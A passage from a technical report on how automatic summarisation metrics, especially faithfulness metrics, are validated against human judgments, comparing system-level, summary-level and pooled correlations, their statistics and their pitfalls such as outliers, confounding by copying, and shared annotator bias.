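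| Pairwise comparison (Gienapp and colleagues) | $0.30 per pair for each quality | Five crowd workers |
| Worker selection (*A Needle in a Haystack*) | $43 per selected worker, before the main task | 200 candidates for 12 places |

The $10 figure assumes that annotators earn $20 an hour and spend 30 minutes on each summary, a time estimate that Laban and colleagues attribute to FRANK's creators. The pairwise figure would be higher for faithfulness, since workers would have to read the sources.

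At these rates, a study of four systems and 100 articles would cost $300 with ratings or best-worst scaling and about $4,000 with FRANK's method. For $4,000, a team could use either cheaper method on more than 1,300 articles. The larger sample would reduce random error far more. But workers in the cheaper study spent about a minute on each summary, and at that pace they may all miss the same subtle errors, however many articles the study includes.

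## Why are automatic metrics judged by system-level correlation?

Researchers judge metrics at system level mainly because they use metrics to choose between systems. A metric can do this well even if its scores for single summaries are often wrong, because random errors in the metric's scores and the annotators' ratings largely cancel out when averaged over many documents. Averaging works less well when the systems are close in quality.

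### Three correlations from the same scores

As before, $z_i^j$ and $x_i^j$ are the human and metric scores for system $i$'s summary of document $j$, with $N$ systems and $M$ documents. System-level correlation compares the systems' averages, $\bar x_i$ and $\bar z_i$:

$$r_{\text{sys}} = \mathrm{corr}\left(\{(\bar x_i, \bar z_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}\right)$$

Summary-level correlation compares the scores of the $N$ summaries of one document, then averages the result over documents:

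$$r_{\text{sum}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathrm{corr}\left(\{(x_i^j, z_i^j)\}_{i=1}^{N}\right)$$

Pooled correlation puts all $NM$ summaries in one list and ignores which system and document each came from:

$$r_{\text{pool}} = \mathrm{corr}\left(\{(x_i^j, z_i^j)\}_{i=1,\,j=1}^{N,\,M}\right)$$

In each formula, corr can be Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, or a rank correlation such as Kendall's tau. To calculate tau, count the pairs that both sets of scores put in the same order ($C$) and the pairs they put in opposite orders ($D$). If there are no ties,

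$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

so tau is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

In the following invented example, each cell gives the human score and then the metric score:

| | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 | Document 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 5 / 0.9 | 3 / 0.8 | 5 / 0.7 | 4 / 0.8 | 4.25 / 0.80 |
| System B | 4 / 0.6 | 4 / 0.5 | 3 / 0.8 | 3 / 0.5 | 3.50 / 0.60 |
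| System C | 3 / 0.7 | 2 / 0.6 | 4 / 0.3 | 1 / 0.3 | 2.50 / 0.48 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 | 1 | 1 |

On document 1, the annotators' order is A, B, C and the metric's is A, C, B. Two pairs match and one is reversed, so tau is (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. On documents 2 and 3, only one of the three pairs matches, and on document 4 all three do. The summary-level tau is the average of the four values, 0.17. But the system averages are in the order A, B, C for both the annotators and the metric, so the system-level tau is 1.

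Pooling the 12 summaries gives 66 pairs. The metric puts 31 of them in the same order as the annotators do and 16 in the opposite order, and the other 19 involve a tie. Tau-b, a version of tau that allows for ties, is 0.27.

The same scores therefore make the metric look perfect, poor or mediocre. The perfect result is less impressive than it seems, because a random ranking of three systems would be correct one time in six. The pooled figure is the hardest to interpret, since it mixes differences between systems with differences between documents. A metric that scored all summaries of easy articles high and all summaries of hard ones low could have a good pooled correlation without telling any two systems apart.

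### Conflicting names

Papers use "summary-level" for two of these three measures. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, use it for the average of the correlations within each document, as this report does. Lawrence, Williamson and Shelton (2025), in *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too*, call that average "sample-level" and use "summary-level" for the pooled correlation. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, use a third set of names:

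| What is correlated | Bhandari and colleagues | Lawrence and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| System averages | System level | System-level | System level |
| Summaries of one document, then averaged over documents | Summary level | Sample-level | Input level |
| All summaries at once | – | Summary-level | Global level |

In the worked example, the "summary-level" tau would be 0.17 under one definition and 0.27 under the other. Readers can reliably tell which definition a paper uses only from its formula, and Gao and colleagues found that some papers do not clearly describe how they grouped the scores.

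### Choosing the better system

The best argument for system-level correlation is that it matches what most users of a metric want to know. A team with a new summariser wants to know whether it makes fewer errors than existing ones over many documents, and may never look at the score of a single summary. In the worked example, the metric gets 5 of the 12 within-document comparisons wrong, but a team using it to choose a system would still correctly pick A.

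Zhang and Bansal (2021) explain in *Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation* that summary-level correlation shows whether a metric can reliably compare different systems' summaries of the same document, while system-level correlation shows how well it compares the systems themselves. Tang and colleagues preferred system-level reliability for the same reason when they compared annotation protocols. This reasoning doesn't apply to a metric used to filter or correct single summaries, which needs a different test.

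### How annotator error limits a correlation

Even a perfect metric will disagree with annotators who make mistakes. Suppose that a human score is the system's true quality plus a random error:

$$z_i^j = \mu_i + e_i^j$$

A perfect metric would give each of system $i$'s summaries the score $\mu_i$. If the errors are unrelated to true quality, its Pearson correlation with the human scores is

$$\mathrm{corr}(\mu, z) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\mu,\, \mu + e)}{\sigma_\mu \sigma_z} = \frac{\sigma_\mu^2}{\sigma_\mu \sigma_z} = \frac{\sigma_\mu}{\sigma_z} = \sqrt{R}$$

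where $R = \sigma_\mu^2 / (\sigma_\mu^2 + \sigma_e^2)$ is the reliability of a single judgment, the share of the variance in the scores that comes from real differences. A metric with a correlation of $\rho$ with true quality would have an observed correlation of $\rho\sqrt{R}$. This is known as the attenuation formula.

If single judgments have a reliability of 0.2, no metric can be expected to correlate with them above $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 0.45. A metric that correlates at 0.89 with true quality would therefore show a correlation of only 0.40 with these judgments.

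Averaging over $M$ documents leaves the differences between systems as they were and divides the error variance by $M$. The reliability of the averages is therefore

$$R_M = \frac{\sigma_\mu^2}{\sigma_\mu^2 + \sigma_e^2/M} = \frac{MR}{1 + (M-1)R}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula again, with documents in place of annotators. For 100 documents it gives:

| Reliability of a single judgment | Highest correlation with single judgments | Reliability of averages over 100 documents | Highest correlation with averages |
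|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

The first row shows the case that supporters of system-level correlation have in mind. Averaging removes nearly all of the error, so a low correlation is due to the metric. In the second row, the systems are closer in quality, and a third of the variance in their averages is still error. Raising the reliability to 0.96 would take about 1,200 documents.

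If about 70% of summaries are faithful, a reliability of 0.2 for a single yes-or-no label means that the share of faithful summaries varies across systems with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. A reliability of 0.02 means a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. The four XSum systems in the study by Maynez and colleagues were closer still, with a standard deviation of about 3 points, which implies a reliability below 0.005. Averaging over the study's 500 documents would raise the reliability to 0.7 at most.

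Zhang and Bansal's results show the effect of averaging in real data. They tested metrics on the 100 CNN/DailyMail articles and 25 systems that Bhandari and colleagues had used, once in batches of 20 articles and once on all 100. ROUGE-2, which counts the two-word sequences shared by a summary and a human-written reference, had an average system-level correlation of 0.84 in the batches and 0.96 on the full set. Its summary-level correlation was 0.46 both times. Adding documents makes a summary-level correlation more precise but doesn't raise it, because the correlation is calculated from each document's noisy scores before averaging. The human scores in this test measured how much of the reference's content a summary covered, not how faithful it was.

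### When averaging helps less

The derivation assumes that errors are independent across documents, but annotators' leanings and shared biases carry over from one document to the next. If the same three people judge everything, the averages over 100 documents will be less reliable than they appear in the table.

It also treats every difference among one system's own summaries as error. But a system may summarise one article faithfully and get a name wrong in the next, and a good metric should score the second summary lower. Where annotators label such differences accurately, a metric's correlation with single judgments can be well above the cap in the table.

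For example, Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, estimated that the average of the three experts' faithfulness scores for a single SummEval summary has a reliability of 0.96, so a perfect metric could reach a correlation of 0.98. The largest language model tested as a judge, with 32 billion parameters, had a pooled correlation of only 0.61. Random annotator error can explain very little of that gap. The reliability estimate is probably too high, because the experts had seen one another's scores before they revised their own, but the gap is large.

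Narayanan estimated a reliability of 0.50 for one crowd worker rating the same summaries and 0.83 for the average of five. These figures don't establish that the crowd's scores can rank systems. Differences between systems explained only 1.0% of the variance in the crowd's faithfulness scores, compared with 0.9% expected by chance and 34% for the experts. Differences between articles explained 11% to 16% of the variance in the crowd's scores, depending on the quality rated.

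The crowd workers' agreement therefore had almost nothing to do with which system wrote the summary. Averaging over 100 articles can't recover a ranking from scores that contain so little information about systems. For system-level correlation, the relevant measure of reliability is the share of variance that comes from systems, which ordinary agreement coefficients do not measure.

### Ties within a document

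When labels are yes or no, summary-level correlation is undefined for any document on which every system gets the same label, because there is no order to reproduce. This happens often with few systems or rare errors. In the study by Falke and colleagues, the three systems made errors in 8%, 25% and 26% of their summaries. If those errors were independent, all three systems would get the same label on about 52% of documents. With four systems that are each faithful 90% of the time, the figure would be 66%.

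The researcher then has to leave these documents out or count their correlations as zero, and the choice can matter more than the quality of the metric. In each remaining document of the three-system example, two summaries have the same human label and the third has a different one. A metric that ranks the third correctly still gets a tau-b of only 0.82 if it gives the two tied summaries different scores. Such a metric has made no mistakes, but its summary-level correlation would be 0.82 if the researcher dropped the undefined documents and 0.39 if they counted as zero. The system averages have no ties, so this problem doesn't arise at system level.

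Metrics produce ties too, especially language models that answer with a whole number from 1 to 5. Gao and colleagues made such scores finer by averaging up to ten answers from the same model. The system-level correlation with human scores hardly changed, while most of the other measures rose as the scores became finer. They had expected finer scores to help, and they consider this insensitivity a weakness of system-level correlation. It is an advantage when comparing a judge that gives whole numbers with a metric that gives decimals, because the result depends less on the format of the scores.

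### From evaluation campaigns to Bhandari and colleagues

The practice grew out of two series of contests between systems, the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), which the US standards agency NIST began in 2001, and their successor, TAC. Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE in 2004 and tested it by measuring how well systems' average ROUGE scores on DUC data correlated with their average human scores.

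These campaigns suited system-level correlation because they had many entrants. In *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality*, Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth (2020) used data from 58 systems on 48 topics in TAC 2008 and 55 systems on 44 topics in TAC 2009. They treat system-level and summary-level correlation as the two standard tests of a metric. Their own metric, which checks whether a summary can answer questions drawn from a reference, did best at system level. They suspect that mistakes by its question-answering component explain some of its weaker results on single summaries. A metric's random mistakes average out across documents, as annotators' do.

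Besides testing inconsistent TAC assessors, Owczarzak and colleagues examined how stable two automatic metrics, ROUGE and CLASSY, were when human scores were inconsistent. According to Gao and colleagues, that work found that system-level correlation is more robust to inconsistent annotation.

Early work on factual errors did not always judge metrics by system-level correlation. *Assessing The Factual Accuracy of Generated Text* (Goodrich, Rao and colleagues, 2019) tested metrics that extract facts from a text, such as a person's birthplace, and compare them with the facts in a reference. The researchers had only one summariser, so they could not have calculated a system-level correlation, and they do not argue for using one. The summariser wrote opening sections for Wikipedia articles, and four people rated the accuracy of 30 of these against the real opening sections. The researchers then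 correlated the metrics' scores with the human scores across individual texts.

On 30 texts drawn from all of Wikipedia, the best fact-based metric had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.45 with the human scores, and ROUGE-2 had 0.44. The 95% confidence interval around 0.45 runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.7, so 30 texts are too few to show which metric is better. Alpha was 0.75, which implies a reliability of about 0.92 for the average of four raters and caps the correlation at about 0.96, so annotator error was not the main limit. The raters also ignored any claim that the reference neither supported nor contradicted. An invented detail could therefore pass, which makes their scores a poor guide to faithfulness in the strict sense.

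Bhandari and colleagues compared how well metrics correlate with human scores at system level and at summary level. For 100 CNN/DailyMail articles and 25 systems, crowd workers checked which facts from the reference summary appeared in each system's summary. Only the TAC 2008 data clearly showed the pattern that earlier studies had reported, in which metrics do well at system level and poorly on single summaries. On CNN/DailyMail, some metrics did better at summary level. The most extreme case was MoverScore, which compares the meanings of words in the summary and the reference. For the 11 extractive systems, which copy sentences from the article, its correlation with the human scores was 0.74 at summary level and 0.05 at system level.

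This result is more likely to come from how extractive systems differ than from random annotator error, which should lower the summary-level figure more than the system-level one. Extractive systems may differ a great deal on any one article, depending on which sentences they pick, but be close on average. Averaging would then remove the large differences that MoverScore detects and leave small ones, which a slight bias towards one system's style can reverse. With only 11 systems, the 0.05 is imprecise, but a team that had seen only the 0.74 would have trusted MoverScore to rank these systems.

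### Later comparisons

Zhang and Bansal found the usual pattern when they compared 15 existing metrics on four datasets. Every metric had a higher Pearson correlation at system level than at summary level on every dataset where they could run it. On their new XSum data, for example, ROUGE-2 had a correlation of 0.93 at system level and 0.53 at summary level. For the data from Bhandari and colleagues, they used all 25 systems together, and mixing extractive and abstractive systems can hide a failure within one group. MoverScore's two correlations were nearly equal on this data, at 0.40 for system level and 0.39 for summary level.

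*OpinSummEval* (Shen and Wan, 2023) tested 26 metrics on 14 systems' summaries of customer reviews. Some metrics did better at summary level than at system level. On whether a summary reports reviewers' opinions correctly, ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, had a tau of −0.29 at system level and 0.00 at summary level. Metrics with a statistically significant system-level correlation always scored higher at system level than at summary level. This is partly because tau has to reach about 0.4 to be significant with 14 systems, so selecting the significant metrics also selects those with high system-level correlations.

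Gao and colleagues tested how repeatable the ranking of the metrics themselves is. They scored 32 metrics on data from five tasks, including SummEval, then repeatedly split the documents into two halves and ranked the metrics on each. When the measures used Pearson's correlation, the rankings from the two halves had an average tau of 0.77 for both the pooled and the within-document measures and 0.70 for the system-level measure. When the system-level measure used Kendall's tau instead, the average was only 0.49.

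Averaging removes noise from each score, but its main drawback is that it leaves only as many points as there are systems, which makes the correlation less certain. Still, repeatability alone doesn't determine which level is best. A pooled correlation can rank metrics consistently because it is consistently higher for metrics that recognise easy documents, which doesn't help anyone choose a system.

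### What recent papers report

Papers from 2025 and 2026 differ in the level at which they compare metrics with human scores. On the SummEval data, Katwe and colleagues computed correlations at the system level, while Lawrence and colleagues report only within-document correlations in their main results, where their method reaches 0.41 for faithfulness with Llama-3 8B. Narayanan pools all 1,600 summaries, as does *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, which measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha instead of a correlation. Its two judges, Gemma-3 and Qwen-3.5, have alphas of 0.65 and 0.55 with the experts' faithfulness scores. In their study of averaging bias, Zhang and colleagues compared judges' scores with the labels of single summaries using four correlation coefficients.

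These figures don't show whether one paper's judge is better than another's, even though most of the figures come from the same human scores.

Some system-level correlations also involve no human scores. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) describes entries to a contest whose official metric matched keywords and entities against references written by a language model. Across 21 submissions, that metric had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 with average faithfulness as judged by another language model. The paper warns that both scores come from language models and may agree less on single notes. Averaging would not remove a bias that the two models share, and could make their agreement look stronger by reducing other errors.

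## How far can a system-level correlation be trusted?

A high system-level correlation is good evidence that a metric can tell weak systems from strong ones, but weak evidence that it can order similar ones. In recent datasets, the correlation usually rests on 25 systems or fewer, many of them easy to tell apart. The correlation may also reflect how much the systems copy from the source rather than how faithful they are. More systems and better statistics solve some of these problems, but no statistic corrects a bias the annotators share.

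### Too few systems

Averaging leaves one point per system, and a handful of points can line up by chance. If a metric's scores have nothing to do with quality, every order of the systems is equally likely:

| Systems | Pairs | Chance of a perfect order | Kendall's tau in 95% of random orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 in 6 | −1 to 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 in 120 | −0.8 to 0.8 |
| 16 (SummEval) | 120 | negligible | −0.36 to 0.36 |
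| 58 (TAC 2008) | 1,653 | negligible | −0.18 to 0.18 |

A correlation that is clearly above chance still needs a margin of error. In their 2021 paper, Deutsch and colleagues calculated one by bootstrapping, which uses the study's own data to imitate repeat studies:

1. Draw $N$ systems at random from the $N$ in the study, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw $M$ documents in the same way.
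3. Build new tables of human and metric scores from these systems and documents, and calculate the correlation.
4. Repeat many times and take the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

Redrawing only the documents would show how precisely the study measured the metric on these particular systems. But researchers mostly use metrics on new systems, so the choice of systems also adds uncertainty. To test each method, the team split each dataset's systems and documents in half, calculated a 95% interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other. It should do so about 95% of the time. On SummEval, the intervals contained the correlation 70% of the time when the team redrew only documents, 81% when it redrew only systems, and 98% when it redrew both.

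For ROUGE-2 and SummEval's relevance scores, the interval for tau ran from −0.09 to 0.84. If there are no ties, a metric puts $(1-\tau)/2$ of system pairs in the wrong order, and the paper gives this range as 9% to 54%. The true value is more likely to be near the middle than at either end, but the interval includes zero, so ROUGE-2 may order systems no better than chance. On TAC 2008, with 58 systems, the interval was 0.49 to 0.74, or 13% to 26% of pairs in the wrong order.

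Comparing two metrics can be easier than measuring one precisely, because both are evaluated on the same systems and affected by the same annotator errors. Deutsch and colleagues recommend a permutation test, which swaps the two metrics' scores for randomly chosen summaries and counts how often the swapped data produce as large a difference as the real data. They tested it on ROUGE-1 and a deliberately damaged version that used only some of each summary's words. The permutation test detected the damage more often than bootstrapping. Williams' test, the usual choice in machine translation, almost never detected it.

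On SummEval, the permutation test found that two metrics, QAEval and BERTScore, had significantly higher system-level correlations than some of the others. QAEval is the question-answering metric from the previous section, and BERTScore compares the meanings of words in the summary and a reference. The test found no significant difference between the two.

### Similar systems

A system-level correlation counts every pair of systems, including pairs so unequal in quality that almost any metric would order them correctly. Developers usually have to compare systems that are closer in quality. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, surveyed 23 papers that introduced new systems and tested them on CNN/DailyMail. The two best systems in each paper were on average 0.49 ROUGE-1 points apart, on a scale of 0 to 100.

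They then recalculated tau using only pairs with ROUGE-1 scores less than 0.5 points apart:

| Human scores | All pairs | Pairs less than 0.5 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval, relevance | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Bhandari and colleagues, content | 0.73 | 0.00 |

About a fifth of SummEval's 120 pairs were this close, so a tau of 0.08 means roughly 13 pairs were in the right order and 11 in the wrong order. BERTScore did better, with a tau of 0.42 on the fifth of pairs it scored most similarly, but its tau for all pairs was 0.77.

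Annotator error may explain part of the drop. When the team drew two random sets of 100 documents and ranked the systems by their human scores on each, the two rankings had a tau of only about 0.8 to 0.85. Some 8% to 10% of pairs changed order, presumably those with the closest human scores. Suppose a metric orders close pairs correctly 80% of the time and the human scores do so 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, they will agree on 56% of pairs (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4), which gives a useful metric a tau of only 0.12.

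Given the near-zero figures, a gain of 0.5 ROUGE points is not good evidence that people would prefer the new system. The figures don't prove that ROUGE fails on close pairs, though, because the two systems in some pairs may be equally good, in which case similar scores are correct.

The 2022 paper also proposes calculating a metric's system scores on the whole test set, which requires no extra annotation. Researchers normally validate a metric on only the 100 or so documents that annotators have judged, whereas the CNN/DailyMail test set has 11,490. Using the whole test set cut the variance of the metrics' system scores by about 99%. The confidence intervals for the correlations became 51% narrower on SummEval and 16% narrower on the data from Bhandari and colleagues.

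Those two figures come from resampling only the documents. When Deutsch and colleagues also resampled the systems, the intervals shrank by just 14% and 12%. Scoring more documents reduces noise in the metric's scores, but it doesn't add systems or human judgments.

Both papers used human scores for relevance, content or overall quality. Nobody seems to have repeated their analyses with faithfulness scores, although such a study may exist. Faithfulness could give better results because experts agree on it more than on relevance, or worse results because the best systems' scores are very close together.

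### Copying and other confounders

Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) ran the nearest equivalent test for faithfulness in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*. They used SummEval's expert faithfulness scores to check how often metrics order two systems correctly. One of these metrics was DAE, which checks whether the article supports each grammatical link between words in the summary. They then repeated the check on similar systems that all scored above 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness and copied relatively little from the article.

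| Measure | All pairs | Pairs of similar systems |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 79% | 38% |
| DAE | 80% | 38% |
| Density (length of copied passages) | 81% | 40% |
| FactCC-style metric trained to ignore density | 85% | 59% |

Density is the average length of the passages that a summary copies from its article. It does not take the summary's meaning into account, yet it ranked the systems as accurately as the two faithfulness metrics did. Systems that copy whole sentences make few errors, so density separates them from systems that reword heavily and make more. It cannot show which systems make fewer errors when they all copy to a similar extent.

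FactCC and DAE may also rely partly on density. Across individual summaries, FactCC had a correlation of 0.36 with the human scores and 0.59 with density, while DAE had correlations of 0.38 and 0.76. To reduce this dependence, Durmus and colleagues trained a new metric alongside a second model trained to predict density from the metric's internal representation of the summary, and adjusted the metric to make that prediction harder. The new metric had a correlation of only 0.28 with density and did better on both sets of pairs.

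The figures for similar systems are imprecise. A random order would get 50% on average, but even with a dozen systems in the group, about one random order in seven would score 38% or less, so 38% is not clearly worse than chance. The human order is also uncertain, because many of SummEval's systems are almost tied on faithfulness. The test does show that 80% accuracy over all pairs doesn't prove that a metric detects unfaithful statements, since density is equally accurate.

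*On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (2022) argues that metrics that use no human-written reference favour the output of their own underlying model and of similar models. A language model used as a judge could therefore rank a related system too highly, however many documents it scores.

Confounding is worse when researchers pool summaries from several datasets. In the FRANK data, 43% of CNN/DailyMail summaries and 92% of XSum summaries contained errors. A metric that only identified the dataset would have a pooled correlation of about 0.5 with yes-or-no faithfulness labels. Pagnoni and colleagues noticed the problem when they plotted the scores of FEQA, a question-answering metric. FEQA's scores rose with the human scores across the whole collection but hardly at all within any one system's summaries.

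Their solution was partial correlation. Let $C$ be the combination of system and dataset that a summary came from. They predicted both the metric score $M$ and the human score $H$ from $C$, and correlated what was left over:

$$\rho\,(M - \hat M(C),\; H - \hat H(C))$$

Because $C$ is a category, the prediction is the group's average score, so the method compares each summary with others by the same system on the same dataset. FEQA's partial Pearson correlation was 0.00. The highest was 0.27, for a version of BERTScore that compares the summary with the article. FactCC was second at 0.20, with 0.36 on CNN/DailyMail but only 0.07 on XSum.

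These low partial correlations are a reason for caution about the metrics, but they don't measure how well a metric ranks systems. Partial correlation subtracts each system's average, which removes the differences that a ranking depends on. A metric that ordered all the systems perfectly but scored each system's summaries at random around the right average would have a partial correlation of 0. A better measure for system rankings is a separate correlation within each dataset. In FRANK, this leaves only five systems for CNN/DailyMail and four for XSum, so a random ordering of the XSum systems would have a 1 in 24 chance of being perfect.

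### Outliers

One very bad system can inflate the Pearson correlation between metric and human scores, just as it can inflate split-half reliability. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) gives an example from the 2019 metrics contest at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Across 22 English–German systems, the metric YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 with human scores, which dropped to −0.01 when two outlying systems were removed. BLEU's correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.81. BLEU counts word sequences shared with a reference translation.

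They recommend removing outliers before calculating Pearson's correlation, and give a rule based on the systems' human scores $s$:

$$\mathrm{MAD} = 1.483 \times \mathrm{median}\,|s - \mathrm{median}(s)|, \qquad z = \frac{s - \mathrm{median}(s)}{\mathrm{MAD}}$$

The rule discards any system whose $z$ is above 2.5 or below −2.5. It uses medians because an outlier would distort the mean and standard deviation. It does not use the metric's scores because an unusual metric score may be a mistake that the correlation should reflect.

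The rule would discard every SummEval system with an average faithfulness score below about 4.5, including the one at 3.27, because ten of the 16 systems lie within 0.09 points of one another. A Pearson correlation across all 16 therefore depends heavily on how a metric scores the few worst systems.

Outliers can also lower a metric's correlation. YiSi-2 gave a very high score to one poor English–Russian system, and removing that system raised the metric's correlation from −0.77 to 0.13. Reporting only the higher figure would hide a serious scoring error, so it makes sense to report both.

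Narrowing the comparison to the best few systems makes the correlation unstable, because it is calculated from so few points. For German–English, BLEU's correlation was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four. Mathur and colleagues conclude that low correlations among top systems may be noise, and do not prove that metrics work less well on strong systems.

### Pairwise and soft pairwise accuracy

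In 2021, WMT replaced Pearson's correlation with pairwise accuracy, partly because of outliers. Pairwise accuracy is the share of system pairs that a metric puts in the same order as the human scores do. A single outlier among 16 systems belongs to only 15 of the 120 pairs. A metric that placed the outlier correctly and ordered the rest at random would have an expected accuracy of 56%, but its Pearson correlation could be close to 1.

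Pairwise accuracy is easy to explain to users, but it adds no information beyond Kendall's tau. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* that it equals $(\tau + 1)/2$ when there are no ties. It is therefore just as uncertain when there are few systems, and easy pairs inflate it in the same way.

It also treats a near-tie like a clear difference. If the human scores of two systems are almost identical, the metric gets full credit or none practically by chance. It can take only a limited number of values. In the 2022 English–German data, it gave 21 metrics 11 different scores, with five metrics tied on one of them.

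Thompson and colleagues propose soft pairwise accuracy, which compares how strong the evidence is for each order. For every pair of systems $i$ and $j$, a permutation test randomly swaps the two systems' scores on each document. The p-value is the share of swapped datasets in which $i$'s lead is at least as large as in the real data. A value near 0 means that $i$ is clearly better, a value near 1 means that $j$ is, and 0.5 means that the scores cannot separate them. With $p^h_{ij}$ from the human scores, $p^m_{ij}$ from the metric and $N$ systems,

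$$\mathrm{SPA} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - |p^h_{ij} - p^m_{ij}|\right)$$

Four invented pairs show the difference:

| Human p-value | Metric p-value | Pairwise credit | Soft credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.45 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.03 |

In the second row, neither the human scores nor the metric's scores separate the systems, so the metric loses little credit for ranking them in the opposite order. In the third row, the metric's scores clearly separate the systems but the human scores do not, so the metric loses almost half the credit even though both rank the same system higher.

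On six WMT datasets, the soft version found 31% more significant differences between metrics on average, and its ranking of the metrics changed less when Thompson and colleagues left out some of the systems. WMT made it the official system-level measure in 2024. According to Deutsch and colleagues (2021), Owczarzak and colleagues argued for a similar measure in summarisation in 2012, which counts the pairs on which a metric and the human scores agree about significant differences.

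Soft pairwise accuracy would need care with faithfulness scores. Its permutation test accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of documents, so if the same three annotators judged everything, their biases could make the human p-values too extreme. A metric that gave every system the same score would also do quite well, because all its p-values would be 0.5. It would receive at least half credit on every pair and nearly full credit on pairs whose human scores are almost tied. SummEval's ten most faithful systems account for 45 of its 120 pairs, and many of those may be near-ties.

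The measure also works poorly when metrics are computed on the full test set. With 11,490 documents, a metric may show clear differences between systems that human judgements of only 100 documents cannot confirm, and it would score lower for being more precise.

Both versions of pairwise accuracy depend on which systems are in the study. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One*, split WMT's human scores into adequacy (whether a translation conveys the meaning) and fluency. The two scores ranked 26% to 33% of system pairs differently. The systems differed more in adequacy, so the overall human ranking matched the adequacy order on 96% of pairs and the fluency order on 76%. This gave metrics that measure adequacy an advantage under both versions. Other metrics might have scored higher if the systems had differed mainly in fluency.

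Shayegh and colleagues tried to restore the balance by adding artificial systems. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, object that these do not resemble real systems, and change the weights of the real ones instead. They describe the balance by

$$\beta = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_f^2}$$

where $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_f^2$ are the weighted variances of the systems' adequacy and fluency scores. The researcher chooses a value for $\beta$, and an algorithm finds the most even set of weights that produces it. There is no correct value, because nobody knows what mix of systems a metric will meet in future.

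Scoring faithfulness alone avoids the conflict with fluency, but the same conflict could arise between different kinds of error. If systems differ mainly in how much they invent, a metric that detects only invented details will rank them well, even if it misses every sentence that misrepresents the article.

### Bias that annotators share

All these measures treat the average human score as correct, even if the annotators share a bias. If the bias varies across systems with standard deviation $\sigma_b$ and is unrelated to their true quality, which varies with standard deviation $\sigma_t$, then a perfect metric's correlation with the human averages is at most

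$$\frac{\sigma_t}{\sqrt{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_b^2}}$$

When the two standard deviations are equal, a perfect metric's correlation is limited to 0.71, and adding documents does not raise that limit. A metric with exactly the same bias as the annotators would reach a correlation of 1 and appear better than the perfect metric.

At WMT 2020, crowd workers scored nine sets of Chinese–English translations, with roughly 1,700 ratings per set, and ranked a human translation last. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark individual errors in the same nine sets and one more. That human translation then came second, behind another human translation.

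The professionals and the WMT workers also used different methods. The workers compared each translation with a reference and did not judge the same documents for every system. But a second crowd, which rated all ten sets of translations on a seven-point scale, also put the human translation only seventh. Freitag and colleagues found that most automatic metrics agreed with the professionals better than the WMT workers did. Treating the workers' scores as the standard would therefore have penalised some metrics for agreeing with the professionals.

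Summarisation has the same weakness. SummEval's crowd workers seem to have confused good writing with faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that annotators forgive one bad sentence among several good ones. If so, systems that write longer summaries may benefit in every sample.

Judging metrics on single summaries would not avoid this problem, because the bias is already in the individual labels. Researchers can look for the bias by having experts recheck a random sample of each system's summaries, including those the annotators labelled faithful. If the annotators missed far more errors for one system than for another, the ranking needs correcting before anyone uses it to validate a metric.

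## When should metrics be judged on single summaries instead?

A metric needs testing on single summaries when someone will act on its score for a single summary. A news app might use the metric to block unfaithful summaries or warn readers about them, and a developer might use it to remove unfaithful examples from training data. Mistakes then do harm directly, because the scores aren't averaged and errors can't cancel out.

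A system-level correlation does not show how often a metric makes such mistakes. Suppose three systems each summarise 100 articles, and a metric flags a fifth of the unfaithful summaries and none of the faithful ones:

| | Unfaithful summaries | Flagged by the metric |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 10 | 2 |
| System B | 20 | 4 |
| System C | 30 | 6 |

The metric ranks the systems perfectly, with a Pearson correlation of 1, but misses 48 of the 60 unfaithful summaries. It catches one fifth of each system's unfaithful summaries, and dividing every count by five leaves the correlation unchanged, so the misses don't lower it.

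### TRUE

Honovich and colleagues argue in *TRUE* that system-level correlations are not very informative about a metric that has to make a yes-or-no decision on each text. They designed *TRUE* to show how many unfaithful texts a metric catches and how many faithful ones it wrongly flags.

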